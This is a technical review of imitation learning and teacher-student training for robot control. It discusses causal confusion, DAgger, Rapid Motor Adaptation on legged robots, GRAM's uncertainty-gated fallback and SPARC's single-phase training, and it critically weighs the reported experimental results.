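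A learner can also gain the on-policy advantage without a live demonstrator, by practising by itself or in a simulator and adjusting its behaviour until its runs resemble the recordings as a whole. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar bound for this approach, which includes generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

They then trained neural networks to control two simulated running robots whose target speed changed between episodes. The demonstrator knew the target speed, but on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, the learner observed only whether it was running too fast or too slow. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the learner received the target speed only after 200 of 1,000 steps. Adding the last few states and actions to the input made the cloned policies worse on both robots. Adding this history did not sharply worsen the DAgger policies, which eventually predicted the demonstrator's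 actions better with it than without it.

The comparison between cloning and DAgger was not quite even. Both had the same computing budget, but on HalfCheetah cloning used 25 recorded runs, while DAgger added nine rounds of 20 new runs. Some of DAgger's lead may come from the additional labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) avoids this problem by matching the number of labels in its own comparison. However, additional labels cannot explain why history hurt cloning, because the cloned policies with and without history learned from the same runs.

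### Brake lights and copied actions

More input can make a cloned policy worse even when the demonstrator has no privileged information. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the light. When that network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, which happens only if the car is already braking. If the dashboard is masked during training, the network has to predict braking from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

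The light is a by-product of the demonstrator's action, like the last grip in the box example. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without. When driving, the policy with past positions went little more than half as far as the other and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. Testing a policy on more recordings therefore doesn't reveal the fault, and may even favour the worse policy.

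They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by running the network or by asking the demonstrator about selected situations. On two simple control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger. But removing the last grip from the inputs would not solve the box problem. After a successful switch to 20 N, the box no longer slips, and without a record of the last grip the robot could not distinguish it from a light box. A learner facing a hidden context therefore needs its history, including the by-products of earlier actions.

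*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the repetition of past actions the copycat problem and tries to remove it using recordings alone. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such methods can have strong guarantees, because they prove that, in general, preventing compounding errors requires interaction. More varied recordings can still help in particular cases. In *BPP* (2026), Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues tested cloned policies for a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Average success was 14.4 per cent without history and 12.8 per cent with regularly sampled past images. Some policies with history made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when the gripper was empty.

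Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to the recordings covering only a small fraction of the histories a robot can produce. In simulation, training a network to output the number of buttons pressed made it more accurate on recordings but cut its success rate from 56 to 19 per cent. Giving the policy only a few key images, such as one of a drawer opening, raised the average success rate on the real robot to 53.6 per cent. On one task, however, the policy with ordinary history did equally well once it was trained on enough demonstrations.

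A similar problem arises when an operator corrects a robot as it runs. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) let an operator take over from a large pretrained robot policy and trained a small network to add the missing correction. Suppose the large policy commands 5 N and the operator commands 20 N, so the correction is 15 N. If the small network receives the 5 N command as an input, it can learn to cancel that command and must then predict the operator's whole action. Guo and colleagues therefore withheld that input. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent.

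### Disturbances hidden from the demonstrator too

The demonstrator knows the weight of the box, but some conditions are hidden from both the demonstrator and the robot. Suppose floor vibration shakes the box and also changes the recorded grip, so that strong shaking and firm grips tend to occur together. A cloned policy will learn to squeeze when the box shakes, although the demonstrator never intended this.

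Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, handle both kinds of hidden condition using recordings alone. They write the recorded action as

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + e_t

where u_t is a condition only the demonstrator observes, and e_t is a disturbance that neither observes, with an average of zero. Unlike the context in Swamy and colleagues' model, u_t may change during an episode. The goal is a policy π_h that gives the best estimate of the intended action from the history h_t.

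The method needs two conditions. The disturbance must simply add to the action, as in the formula, and it must be independent of the disturbance k or more steps earlier. The history up to step t − k then carries no information about e_t. If one averages over all moments that share the same older history, the disturbance cancels:

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

The older history serves as an instrumental variable, which in econometrics is a quantity related to the input but not to the noise. Shao and colleagues first train a model to generate plausible recent histories from older ones. They then fit the policy to the generated histories, because the real ones contain traces of the disturbance.

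In tests on Ant, HalfCheetah and a one-legged hopper, the target speed varied during each run and noise affected states and actions. The new method scored highest on all three, while ordinary cloning failed with or without history. The new method's scores fell as k rose from 1 to 20, since older history is less informative about the present. Its worst-case loss still grows with T², as is usual for methods without live correction. Engineers must know k or an upper limit for it, and they generally cannot confirm their choice from the recordings.

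### When imitation is impossible

If a disturbance lasts through the whole episode, the recordings may not be enough to separate it from the demonstrator's intention. A demonstrator who means to grip with 5 N while a steady disturbance adds 2 N leaves the same recording as one who means to use 7 N. Shao and colleagues note that if the disturbance does not simply add to the action, one can at best put limits on what the demonstrator would have done.

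Privileged information can also be impossible to replace. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a self-driving car that has no microphone and imitates a driver who responds to car horns. The car can infer when a horn must be sounding if it has cameras facing forward, backward and sideways. Without the side camera, no policy can score better than 0.5 on average, while the driver scores 1. They also give a test that uses a causal diagram to determine whether an imitator can match the demonstrator in every system that fits the diagram.

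Swamy and colleagues avoid this impossibility by assuming that the context persists and keeps affecting what the learner observes. If the box changed at every step, the robot would learn from a slip only how heavy the previous box was, and it would be wrong half the time no matter how long it practised.

Practice can also fail if the hidden conditions change afterwards. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot in a maze with an unmeasured wind that also disturbed its compass. During training, the compass helped to predict the demonstrator's turns. When the wind changed, all four ordinary imitation methods scored 0 per cent in both mazes, although three of them, including GAIL, had practised in the simulator. Methods that used a causal diagram to exclude the compass reached up to 91 per cent in the smaller maze. The two groups had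 performed about equally well under the training wind, so testing under that wind would not have revealed the fault.

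## A four-legged robot with a load on its back: Rapid Motor Adaptation

Robot engineers call imitation in a simulator teacher-student training when the demonstrator is a program. A teacher network receives privileged information from the simulator, and a student network learns to reproduce the teacher's output using only what the robot's sensors provide.

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) showed that a network taught by a privileged teacher could control a four-legged robot, while the same network trained directly by reinforcement learning did not even learn to balance.

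In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the student to estimate a short summary of the hidden conditions instead of copying the teacher's commands. The same walking policy can then use either the teacher's exact summary or the student's estimate.

Their robot was the A1, a fairly cheap 12 kg machine from Unitree with three motors in each leg. Its sensors measure the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body and whether each foot touches the ground, but not the payload, the friction or the strength of the motors. Kumar and colleagues considered it impractical to collect even three to five minutes of walking data under each new condition, because a robot that walks badly falls and breaks. The robot therefore has to adapt within a fraction of a second and learn in simulation how to do so.

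### Seventeen parameters and eight numbers

In the first phase of training, the simulator supplies the hidden conditions as a list e of 17 numbers. Three describe the mass and position of the load, twelve the strength of the individual motors, one the friction and one the height of the ground under the feet. An encoder network μ compresses the list into eight numbers, z, and the policy π receives them along with the 30 sensor readings x and its own previous command:

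z_t = μ(e_t)

a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

The output a_t consists of 12 desired joint angles, which a spring-and-damper law converts into torque, as on the lifting axis.

Nobody specifies what the eight numbers in z should mean. Reinforcement learning adjusts the encoder and the policy together to increase the same reward, so z comes to contain whatever helps the policy choose better commands. If two combinations of load and motor strength require the same way of walking, the encoder can give them the same z.

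The reward favours forward motion up to 0.35 metres per second and subtracts penalties for behaviours such as mechanical work, hard footfalls, jerky torques and slipping feet. When the full penalties applied from the start, the simulated robot learned to stay in place because the penalties for any movement outweighed the reward. Kumar and colleagues therefore began with very small penalties and raised them gradually, while widening the variation in mass, friction and motor strength. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

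The real robot has no access to e, so it cannot compute z. In the second phase, another network, φ, learns to estimate z from the last 50 steps of sensor readings and commands, which cover half a second:

ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50}, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−50}, …, a_{t−1})

Training minimizes the squared difference between the estimate and the encoder's output:

‖ẑ_t − z_t‖²

As in system identification, the evidence comes from the difference between the commands and the motion that follows. This phase took 80 million steps and three hours.

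### Training on the robot's own imperfect estimates

If the simulated robot walked with the true z during data collection, φ would learn only from good walking and would have no training data for stumbles, the same weakness as in behavioural cloning. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a form of DAgger. They ran the policy with φ's own estimates from the beginning, when φ was still random, and trained φ on the resulting motion paired with the true z. They then repeated the process with the improved estimates. The simulator can supply the true z even when the robot is falling, because z depends only on the load, friction and other listed conditions.

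This procedure should also prevent the latching that Swamy and colleagues described. If the recorded commands had depended on the true z, φ could learn to infer z from them, but on the real robot the commands depend on φ's own earlier estimates.

### A fast loop and a slow one

On the A1, the policy runs 100 times a second and the estimator 10 times a second. The two run in parallel without a shared clock, and the policy uses the latest ẑ. The policy can respond to a change in tilt or joint angle within a hundredth of a second, even when ẑ is a tenth of a second old. The delay in ẑ matters little because payload and friction usually change much less often than 10 times a second.

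This division also kept the computing load low enough for a cheap robot. As an alternative, Kumar and colleagues trained a single network that took the whole history as input and output the commands directly. With this network, the robot walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, and its computer could run the network only 10 times a second.

### A thrown load and an oily floor

In one test, the researchers threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back during a run. The body dipped, the steps lost their rhythm, and two of the eight estimated numbers jumped. The robot then recovered its height and roughly its earlier stride period, with larger knee torques.

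As on the lifting axis, unchanged commands would let the body sag under the extra 49 newtons. With the new ẑ, the policy can command straighter knees and hold the body at its former height. The estimator updates ẑ within about a tenth of a second of the impact, and after half a second its input covers only motion with the load on board.

For the other test, they poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. In the run they plotted, the feet began to slip after about two seconds, two of the estimated numbers changed, and the robot regained its stride with slightly higher knee torque. The robot crossed the sheet in 90 per cent of runs.

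In both plots, the estimate stayed at its new level after the gait recovered. A useful estimate should do this, because the floor was still slippery and returning to the old value would bring back the old commands. But each plot covers a single run and only two of the eight numbers, and different numbers responded in the two tests. The plots show that the estimate responded to each event, but not that any one number measures load or friction.

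### Comparison with other controllers

The simulation results come from far more runs. Kumar and colleagues trained each controller three times and tested each version in 1,000 episodes. The test conditions varied a little more widely than those in training, with payloads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg.

| Controller | Success rate | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| True parameters, through the encoder | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
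| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Domain randomization, no estimate | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Explicit estimate of the parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| RMA's policy without the estimator | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Search for a good z by trial runs | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

RMA closed about four fifths of the gap between domain randomization and the controller with the true parameters. Even that controller failed in almost a quarter of episodes, so most of RMA's failures probably had causes other than a wrong estimate, such as rough terrain or commands that a better estimate would not have improved.

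Frequent changes in the hidden conditions made the test severe. Each step had a 1 per cent chance of a change, which at 100 steps a second means about one change per second. At any moment, there was about a 40 per cent chance that the estimator's half-second window contained motion from both before and after a change. Searching for z by trial runs could not keep up, because it needed 40,000 steps, or nearly seven minutes, to adjust.

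Without the estimator, RMA's policy did 10 points worse than the domain-randomized one, though neither had information about the hidden conditions. This is probably because RMA's policy had learned to rely on z during training, while the domain-randomized policy had learned to walk without it. An adaptive controller can therefore do worse than a plain one if its estimator fails.

### Why the summary was easier to estimate

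The controller with explicit estimates used the same history as RMA to estimate all 17 parameters. It got slightly further than the domain-randomized policy on average but succeeded less often. Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations. First, some parameters have identical effects on the motion, so the controller cannot use the history to tell them apart. Second, an estimate doesn't have to be physically correct, as long as it leads to the right command.

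In Song and Boularias's pushing experiments, only the product of mass and friction was observable. As a simplified example, suppose a robot slowly pushes two equally common kinds of box. One weighs 1 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.8, and the other weighs 4 kg and has a coefficient of 0.2. Both need a push of 7.84 newtons, so the motion does not show which kind the robot is pushing. A network trained to minimize squared error will then output the averages, 2.5 kg and 0.5. A policy that calculates its force from these estimates will push with 2.5 × 0.5 × 9.8 = 12.25 newtons, 56 per cent too much. If the network estimates the product of mass and friction instead, it will output 0.8 for both boxes, and the policy will use the right force.

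The A1's encoder can form summaries of this kind, but the first phase doesn't require it to. Including any useful fact about the hidden conditions in z improves the reward, even if half a second of motion cannot reveal that fact. The encoder is already fixed when the second phase begins. This reduced performance only slightly on the A1, where RMA did nearly as well as the controller with the true parameters, but it became a bigger problem for walking on two legs.

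### Twice the training payload, in a handful of trials

The real tests went well beyond the conditions in training.

| Condition | Training | Simulated test | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0–6 kg | 0–7 kg | Up to 12 kg |
| Friction coefficient | 0.05–4.5 | 0.04–6.0 | Oiled plastic, not measured |
| Motor strength | 90–110% | 88–122% | The robot's own motors |

Kumar and colleagues report a high success rate for the A1 carrying 12 kg, which is its own weight. Under the manufacturer's controller, rated for 5 kg, the robot began to sag and fall at about 8 kg. Under RMA's policy without the estimator, it rarely fell with more than 8 kg but stopped moving forward. The oily floor was probably closer to the training conditions than the heavy payload was, because training included friction coefficients as low as 0.05, compared with about 1 for rubber on concrete.

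The robot also crossed a mattress and uneven foam without failure and stepped down 15 cm in 80 per cent of trials, although training included neither soft ground nor steps. It succeeded in 70 per cent of its attempts at a flight of stairs on a hiking trail.

These percentages are rough. Each indoor figure comes from five trials per method, or two if a method failed badly, so 80 per cent means four successes out of five. A controller that succeeds 55 per cent of the time would still pass all five trials about one time in 20. The 90 per cent on the oily floor must come from a different number of runs, since five trials cannot produce that figure.

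To protect the hardware, Kumar and colleagues did not run the domain-randomized policy on the real robot. They compared RMA only with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA's own policy without the estimator, which had done worse than domain randomization in simulation. The real tests therefore show that this policy needs its estimator, but not that a robot with an estimator outperforms one trained to tolerate the whole range of conditions. Training also does not determine what φ outputs for a 12 kg load, which is outside the training range, so RMA's success at that weight does not show that it would succeed in other conditions outside that range.

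### On two legs

A poor estimate is more likely to make a two-legged robot fall than a four-legged one. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the method to Cassie, a pair of robotic legs with ten motors, in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*. Their encoder compressed 147 parameters into eight numbers, and their estimator used about two seconds of history. Reinforcement learning from scratch produced unnatural gaits, so they also rewarded the policy for following prepared walking motions from a library, and reduced this reward as training progressed.

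In the second phase, the estimator's error stayed too high, apparently because the history did not contain enough information to recover z. The policy had learned with exact values and performed much worse with estimates. For instance, a policy that always receives the exact friction gains nothing during training by allowing for a floor that might be more slippery than it seems.

Their solution, called A-RMA, adds a third phase of training, in which they freeze the estimator and continue to train the policy by reinforcement learning, with the estimates as its input. The policy can then learn how much to rely on the estimates. In simulation, Kumar and colleagues measured the average time before a fall, up to a limit of 20 seconds, and the jerkiness of the joints.

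| Controller | Time before a fall | Jerk | Error in following commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters | 14.2 s | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| A-RMA | 14.0 s | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| RMA | 11.4 s | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| A-RMA with the first estimate kept throughout | 7.1 s | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The third phase almost eliminated the loss from imperfect estimates, although each average covers only 10 episodes. The last row supports estimating continually rather than once at the start, but it exaggerates the difference because the estimator has hardly any motion data at the first step.

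RMA and A-RMA also kept Cassie upright in a second, more accurate simulator at a friction coefficient of 0.2, below the training minimum of 0.3. At that value, Cassie fell under both a conventional model-based controller and a policy without an estimator. Cassie drifted sideways when walking backwards under RMA, but much less under A-RMA.

The real Cassie, controlled by A-RMA, towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg, walked over a wet plastic sheet, and crossed scattered planks and soft foam. Kumar and colleagues repeated the towing and rough-ground tests twice. They did not run plain RMA on the robot for comparison, so the evidence for the third phase comes from simulation.

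### Whether a separate estimator is needed

*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) tested RMA and A-RMA on the same kind of robot and recommends abandoning both. It instead proposes a single policy whose parts are all trained together by reinforcement learning. One part, a small network, condenses the last two seconds of sensor readings and commands, and the policy also receives the last four steps directly. Because the network isn't trained to match a teacher's output, it can learn to extract whatever information increases the reward.

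In simulated training, this policy did about as well as a teacher with the true parameters in walking, running and jumping. RMA failed to learn to run, and A-RMA ended up about as good as a policy with only the short history, as if the fine-tuned policy made no use of the estimate. The researchers then told the real robot to walk in place. It walked forwards quickly under RMA, drifted to the side under A-RMA, and stayed almost where it was under the single policy.

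This can be reconciled with the A1 experiments, where a single network with the whole history walked badly. On Cassie, too, a policy with only the condensed long history did no better than one with only the short history. The policy did better when it had both. Condensing two seconds of motion tends to blur the recent readings, which a balancing robot needs intact.

The comparison gave different results on a humanoid. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances*, trained simulated Unitree G1 robots to imitate recorded human motions. When mass, balance and joint friction varied, RMA succeeded in 77.8 per cent of trials, the policy with long and short history in 74.8 per cent, and a policy with neither history nor an estimate in 73.6 per cent. Under external forces, RMA led the policy with long and short history by more, 51.8 to 43.6 per cent, but on uneven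 terrain it did worse, 75.8 to 79.6 per cent. Switching from the true z to the estimate lowered RMA's success rate by at most 0.4 points in any condition, so the problem found on Cassie hardly appeared.

The two results may be compatible, because the robots, tasks and training procedures differ. But in each case the researchers compared their new method with their own version of RMA, and the new method performed better. Neither comparison shows whether a separate estimator is better in general.

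### What current controllers keep

Teacher-student training is still widely used, though some details have changed. *SOLO* (2026) calls it a standard recipe for legged locomotion, and researchers have also applied RMA-style estimators to robot arms. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) shortened the history from 50 steps to 15 when applying RMA to a humanoid, because each step contained more readings and a long history made training difficult.

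HEFT (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a controller for a 65 kg humanoid called L7, stays especially close to the original RMA. The robot copies the movements of an operator wearing virtual-reality trackers while it carries loads the controller cannot measure. The teacher's encoder outputs 256 numbers instead of eight, and a second network learns to estimate them with the same squared-error loss. A final phase trains the policy on the estimates, as in A-RMA. The real robot walked and squatted with 24 kg in its hands.

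That load was within the training range, unlike the 12 kg on the A1. Liu and colleagues trained with loads of up to 30 kg. They divided each motion into five-second stretches, tested how much an expert policy could carry in each, and kept the training loads below that limit. In simulation, the controller succeeded in 90 per cent of trials with 25 kg and 75 per cent with 30 kg. When trained without the separate limits, it succeeded in 80 per cent with 25 kg and 62 per cent with 30 kg. They did not test the controller without its latent estimate, so the estimate's contribution is unknown.

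Other recent designs train the teacher and the student at the same time, which can prevent the teacher from relying on facts that the student cannot infer. According to *RAIWAY* (2026), Regularized Online Adaptation does this by keeping the teacher's summary predictable from the robot's own history. In the box example, it would discourage a summary that distinguished the two kinds of box. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) also trains both together, but it uses RMA's loss to adjust only the student, so the loss does not directly make the teacher's summary easier to estimate.

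In *Learn to Teach* (Wu, Nal and colleagues, 2025), the student influences the teacher through the training data. The student gradually takes over up to 20 per cent of the steps, and the teacher learns from the situations that result. The student imitates the teacher's actions and has no separate summary to estimate. Because both learn from the same simulated steps, the method needed half as many steps as training them one after the other. With the resulting controller, a Digit humanoid walked over more than 12 kinds of real terrain, including gravel, sand and wet grass.

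Some students imitate both the summary and the actions. In *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026), the teacher receives a history of the forces on the rickshaw's handles, and the student must reproduce the teacher's output from the humanoid's own history. To address errors that build up over long runs, *SOLO* includes the mismatch between teacher and student at the next step in the reward. This makes the student less likely to take actions that lead to situations where it cannot follow the teacher.

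An asymmetric actor-critic also uses privileged information, but without a teacher. The simulator gives the hidden conditions only to the critic, a network that evaluates the policy's actions during training and is not needed afterwards. The policy learns from ordinary sensor readings throughout. According to *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), if the policy receives much less information than the critic, the reward alone may not be enough for it to learn complex behaviour.

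Zhang and colleagues also use an estimator, but they train it to extract numbers from which a second network can predict the robot's next 20 states, rather than to reproduce a teacher's summary. They use these numbers to adjust a frozen policy that had already learned the motions without disturbances. The method succeeded in 80.6 per cent of simulated trials with altered mass, balance and joint friction. Without the prediction task, the success rate fell to 70.4 per cent, below that of the policy with no history.

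On a real G1 with 5 kg on its back, the new controller's average position error was 23 mm, compared with 38 mm for a domain-randomized policy. Most of that difference was present without the load, when the errors were 17 and 29 mm, and the load increased it only slightly.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) bring back an explicit physical parameter in *SplitAdapter*. They argue that a single summary mixes the effects of a load with those of an inaccurate robot model. Their controller for a box-carrying G1 estimates the mass of the box and whether the robot is holding it, and computes separate sets of latent numbers for the box and the robot. Explicit estimates did poorly on the A1, but there the network had to recover 17 parameters with overlapping effects. Here it estimates one mass, which the robot can sense as soon as it lifts the box. In the plotted examples, the estimate quickly approaches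 the true value after lifting.

On the real robot, the controller completed 26 of 27 carrying tasks, while the same policy without adaptation completed 16. With 6 kg boxes, heavier than any in training, the controller completed eight of nine tasks and the policy without adaptation completed two. The evidence for splitting the summary comes only from simulation, because the real tests did not include a controller with a single summary. In simulation with 6 kg boxes, the full version succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, while a version with one combined set of latent numbers, which still had the mass estimate, succeeded in 24.

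## Conditions outside the training range: GRAM and SPARC

Training does not determine what an RMA-style estimator outputs for a condition outside the training range, as with the A1's 12 kg load. Suppose an estimator trained on loads of up to 3 kg is used on a robot carrying 9 kg. It may output the same estimate as it would for a 2 kg load, or for an unloaded robot on ice, and nothing in that estimate indicates that the motion was unlike the training data. The policy then acts on the estimate, which can move the robot's motion even further from the training data, and the next estimate depends on that motion.

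GRAM, a method from 2024, checks whether its estimate of the hidden context is reliable and switches to cautious behaviour if it isn't. SPARC, from 2025, instead changes how the estimator learns and has no such check.

### Measuring doubt about an estimate

*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same teacher-student arrangement as RMA, again with eight numbers in z, but the student estimates them from only the last 16 steps of motion, about a third of a second. The robot is Unitree's four-legged Go2.

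GRAM's estimator has a small additional part called an epinet, which receives the motion history h together with a list of random numbers ξ:

φ(h, ξ) = φ_base(h) + φ_epi(h, ξ)

During training, the output has to match the teacher's z for any random numbers ξ, so the epinet learns to give ξ almost no influence on familiar motion. Training has not removed that influence on unfamiliar motion, where different values of ξ tend to produce different estimates. At each step the robot computes eight estimates. Their average, μ, is the context estimate, and their total variance, σ², measures its uncertainty. This measure can fail because nothing guarantees that the eight estimates will disagree on every kind of unfamiliar motion.

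The policy then receives a blend of the average and a fixed vector z_rob, which stands for "conditions unknown":

z = α·μ + (1 − α)·z_rob

α = exp(−β · max(σ² − δ, 0))

When σ² is below δ, α is 1 and the policy uses the estimate unchanged. As σ² rises above δ, α falls towards 0. Queeney and colleagues set z_rob to a vector of eight zeros, so the blend only shrinks the estimate.

GRAM sets δ and β after training, using values of σ² recorded under conditions inside the training range. Ten per cent of these values exceed δ, and β is chosen so that α is 0.01 at the level that only 1 per cent exceed. Halfway between the two levels, α is 0.1. The robot is therefore slightly more cautious than necessary on about one step in ten, even under conditions inside the training range.

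### Two ways of walking in one network

The fallback works only if the policy walks robustly when it receives eight zeros. Queeney and colleagues train this behaviour and the adaptive one in the same network, using many simulated robots in parallel. Some robots receive the teacher's true z, and the policy learns to make the best use of it. The others receive zeros and face an adversary, a second policy that learns to lower their reward by shoving them. The adversary acts in 5 per cent of the steps and chooses the direction of each shove. The shoves grow during training until one can change a robot's speed by 1 metre per second.

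The two groups swap roles after each update, so a single walk can contain stretches of both kinds. The estimator learns afterwards without the adversary, because its eight estimates should agree under ordinary conditions.

The robust gait was never trained with a 9 kg load either. Queeney and colleagues assume that a gait able to withstand the worst shoves will also withstand other difficult conditions, but they acknowledge that it may fail under extreme conditions that the shoves do not represent.

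### Results within and beyond the range

All training took place on flat, solid ground, with the robot's body mass varied from 1 kg below normal to 3 kg above. Friction, motor strength and errors in the measured joint angles also varied. In simulation, the moderate tests outside this range used a 6 kg load, a 5-degree slope, 5 cm bumps or a frozen rear hip. The hard tests used a 9 kg load, a 10-degree slope, 10 cm bumps or a randomly chosen frozen joint. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how well the robot followed speed commands.

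| Controller | Within range | Moderately outside | Far outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM's training, estimate always trusted | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Teacher-student | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Training against an adversary | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Separate adaptive and robust policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

GRAM came close to the best score in every column, but the second row suggests that the check on the estimate contributed little. Far outside the range, GRAM beat the teacher-student policy by 0.16, and a policy with the same training but no check did so by 0.13. Switching between two separately trained policies brought no benefit. Mixing both kinds of experience within a single walk seems to matter more, since the score far outside the range dropped to 0.46 when each simulated robot kept one role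 for the whole walk.

Whether a load counts as unfamiliar depends on the training range. When Queeney and colleagues extended that range to 9 kg, the ordinary teacher-student policy became the best at carrying 9 kg, and the adversarially trained policy was too conservative. With the narrower range, the adversarially trained policy did better than the teacher-student one. GRAM performed about as well as the better of the two in both cases, since α stayed high for loads in the training range and dropped for loads outside it.

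On the real Go2, each controller made five attempts to walk 6 metres under each condition. The three hardest conditions were these:

| Condition | GRAM | Training against an adversary | Teacher-student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Many of the teacher-student policy's failures happened just as conditions changed, such as on the first step onto the foam. The adversarially trained policy failed because its wide, cautious gait got the robot stuck. GRAM's advantage over the teacher-student policy, 15 successes to 2, is far too large to be due to chance. Its advantage over the adversarially trained policy is less certain. If the two were equally reliable, all three failures would still fall on the adversarially trained policy about one time in nine. The hardware tests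 left out the version without the check, so they cannot show whether the real robot needs it.

### SPARC: one training phase instead of two

In RMA, engineers have to choose one saved version of the policy and encoder before training the estimator. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2025) merges the training phases. SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control) trains the teacher by reinforcement learning while the student's estimator learns to match the teacher's encoder, which is still changing. SPARC regularly copies the student's remaining layers from the teacher.

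As in DAgger, the student collects the training data, here by acting on its own estimates, and both student and teacher learn from that data. Engineers also do not have to choose a saved version, and they can continue training at any time without repeating a second phase.

Most of the tests used the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where a car's mass, power, tyres and drive system are the context. Grooten and colleagues ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their specifications were, trained on the more ordinary 80 per cent and tested on the rest. They compared SPARC with their own version of RMA, a policy that had no information about the car, and one that received the car's true specifications. The table gives the share of unfamiliar cars that each policy drove for a complete lap.

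| Track | No context | RMA | SPARC | True context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 95.2% | 97.1% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Nürburgring | 81.9% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |

SPARC's lead over RMA was large only on the Nürburgring, a 25-kilometre track. RMA failed there with 12 per cent of the familiar cars, compared with 4 per cent for SPARC, so a large part of the gap is not due to unfamiliar conditions. Grooten and colleagues suspect that RMA's estimator fits parts of the context range too closely because it is trained against one frozen encoder, whereas SPARC's learns from many successive versions of the encoder.

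The policy with the true specifications was the fastest with familiar cars on every track. With unfamiliar cars, it completed the fewest laps on two of the three tracks. At Catalunya, it failed with about 15 per cent of the unfamiliar cars, while the policy with no information about the car completed a lap with every one. This is probably because an unusual car's specifications are also an unfamiliar input, and training did not constrain the network's response to them any more than its response to unfamiliar motion. The policy with the true specifications also had no record of recent motion, so its score is not an upper limit on what an adaptive policy can achieve.

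A more controlled test varied the power and mass of a single car. Training covered 75 to 125 per cent of the normal values, and testing covered 50 to 150 per cent. Outside the training range, SPARC completed a lap in 99.9 per cent of the settings, the policy with the true context in 99.3 per cent and RMA in 99.2 per cent. Over three training runs of each method, SPARC failed in one of 960 cases and RMA in eight. RMA performed worst with light cars that had powerful engines.

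SPARC also scored higher than RMA on three simulated walking and running robots in winds up to twice as strong as in training. Grooten and colleagues report average scores of 10,018 for SPARC and 9,034 for RMA on HalfCheetah, 1,348 and 1,308 on the one-legged Hopper, and 2,528 and 2,306 on Walker2d. The results varied too much between training runs for any of these differences to be reliable. On Hopper, the policy given the true wind speed scored 1,710, clearly better than either.

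An update to the game changed its simulated physics, which provided another test. Without retraining, SPARC failed with fewer than 5 per cent of the unfamiliar cars, and the policy given the true specifications failed with around 10 per cent. Those specifications described the car but not the new physics, whereas the recent motion SPARC relied on reflected both. Grooten and colleagues have not tested SPARC on a physical robot.

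### Commands with reversed effects

A heavier load or a stronger engine changes how much a command does. Crossed motor wires or a mirrored joint can reverse what it does, and swapped control channels send it to the wrong motor. Suppose a motor should push with force u, and a command a produces the force g·a, where the gain g is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average squared error of a fixed command is

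½(a − u)² + ½(−a − u)² = a² + u²

This is smallest at a = 0, so the best fixed command is to do nothing. On the lifting axis, a compromise between payloads at least halved the largest error, but here any push that helps with one gain does equal harm with the other. GRAM's fallback would not help either, because with z fixed at zero the policy cannot distinguish the two gains.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem actuator inversion and introduces a set of simulated tasks built around it. In one, a policy has to push a small mass to a goal, and the sign of its force may be reversed. A domain-randomized policy in effect settled on one sign rather than standing still. It scored between 20 and 47 points with that sign, depending on the mass, and between 0 and 1 with the other.

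Their own method estimates the context from recent motion, with an encoder trained to help a second network predict the next change of state. A hypernetwork, a network whose outputs serve as weights in another network, turns this estimate into the weights of a small layer inside the policy, whereas RMA gives the policy its estimate as an additional input. The prediction network and the critic also use the same generated layer.

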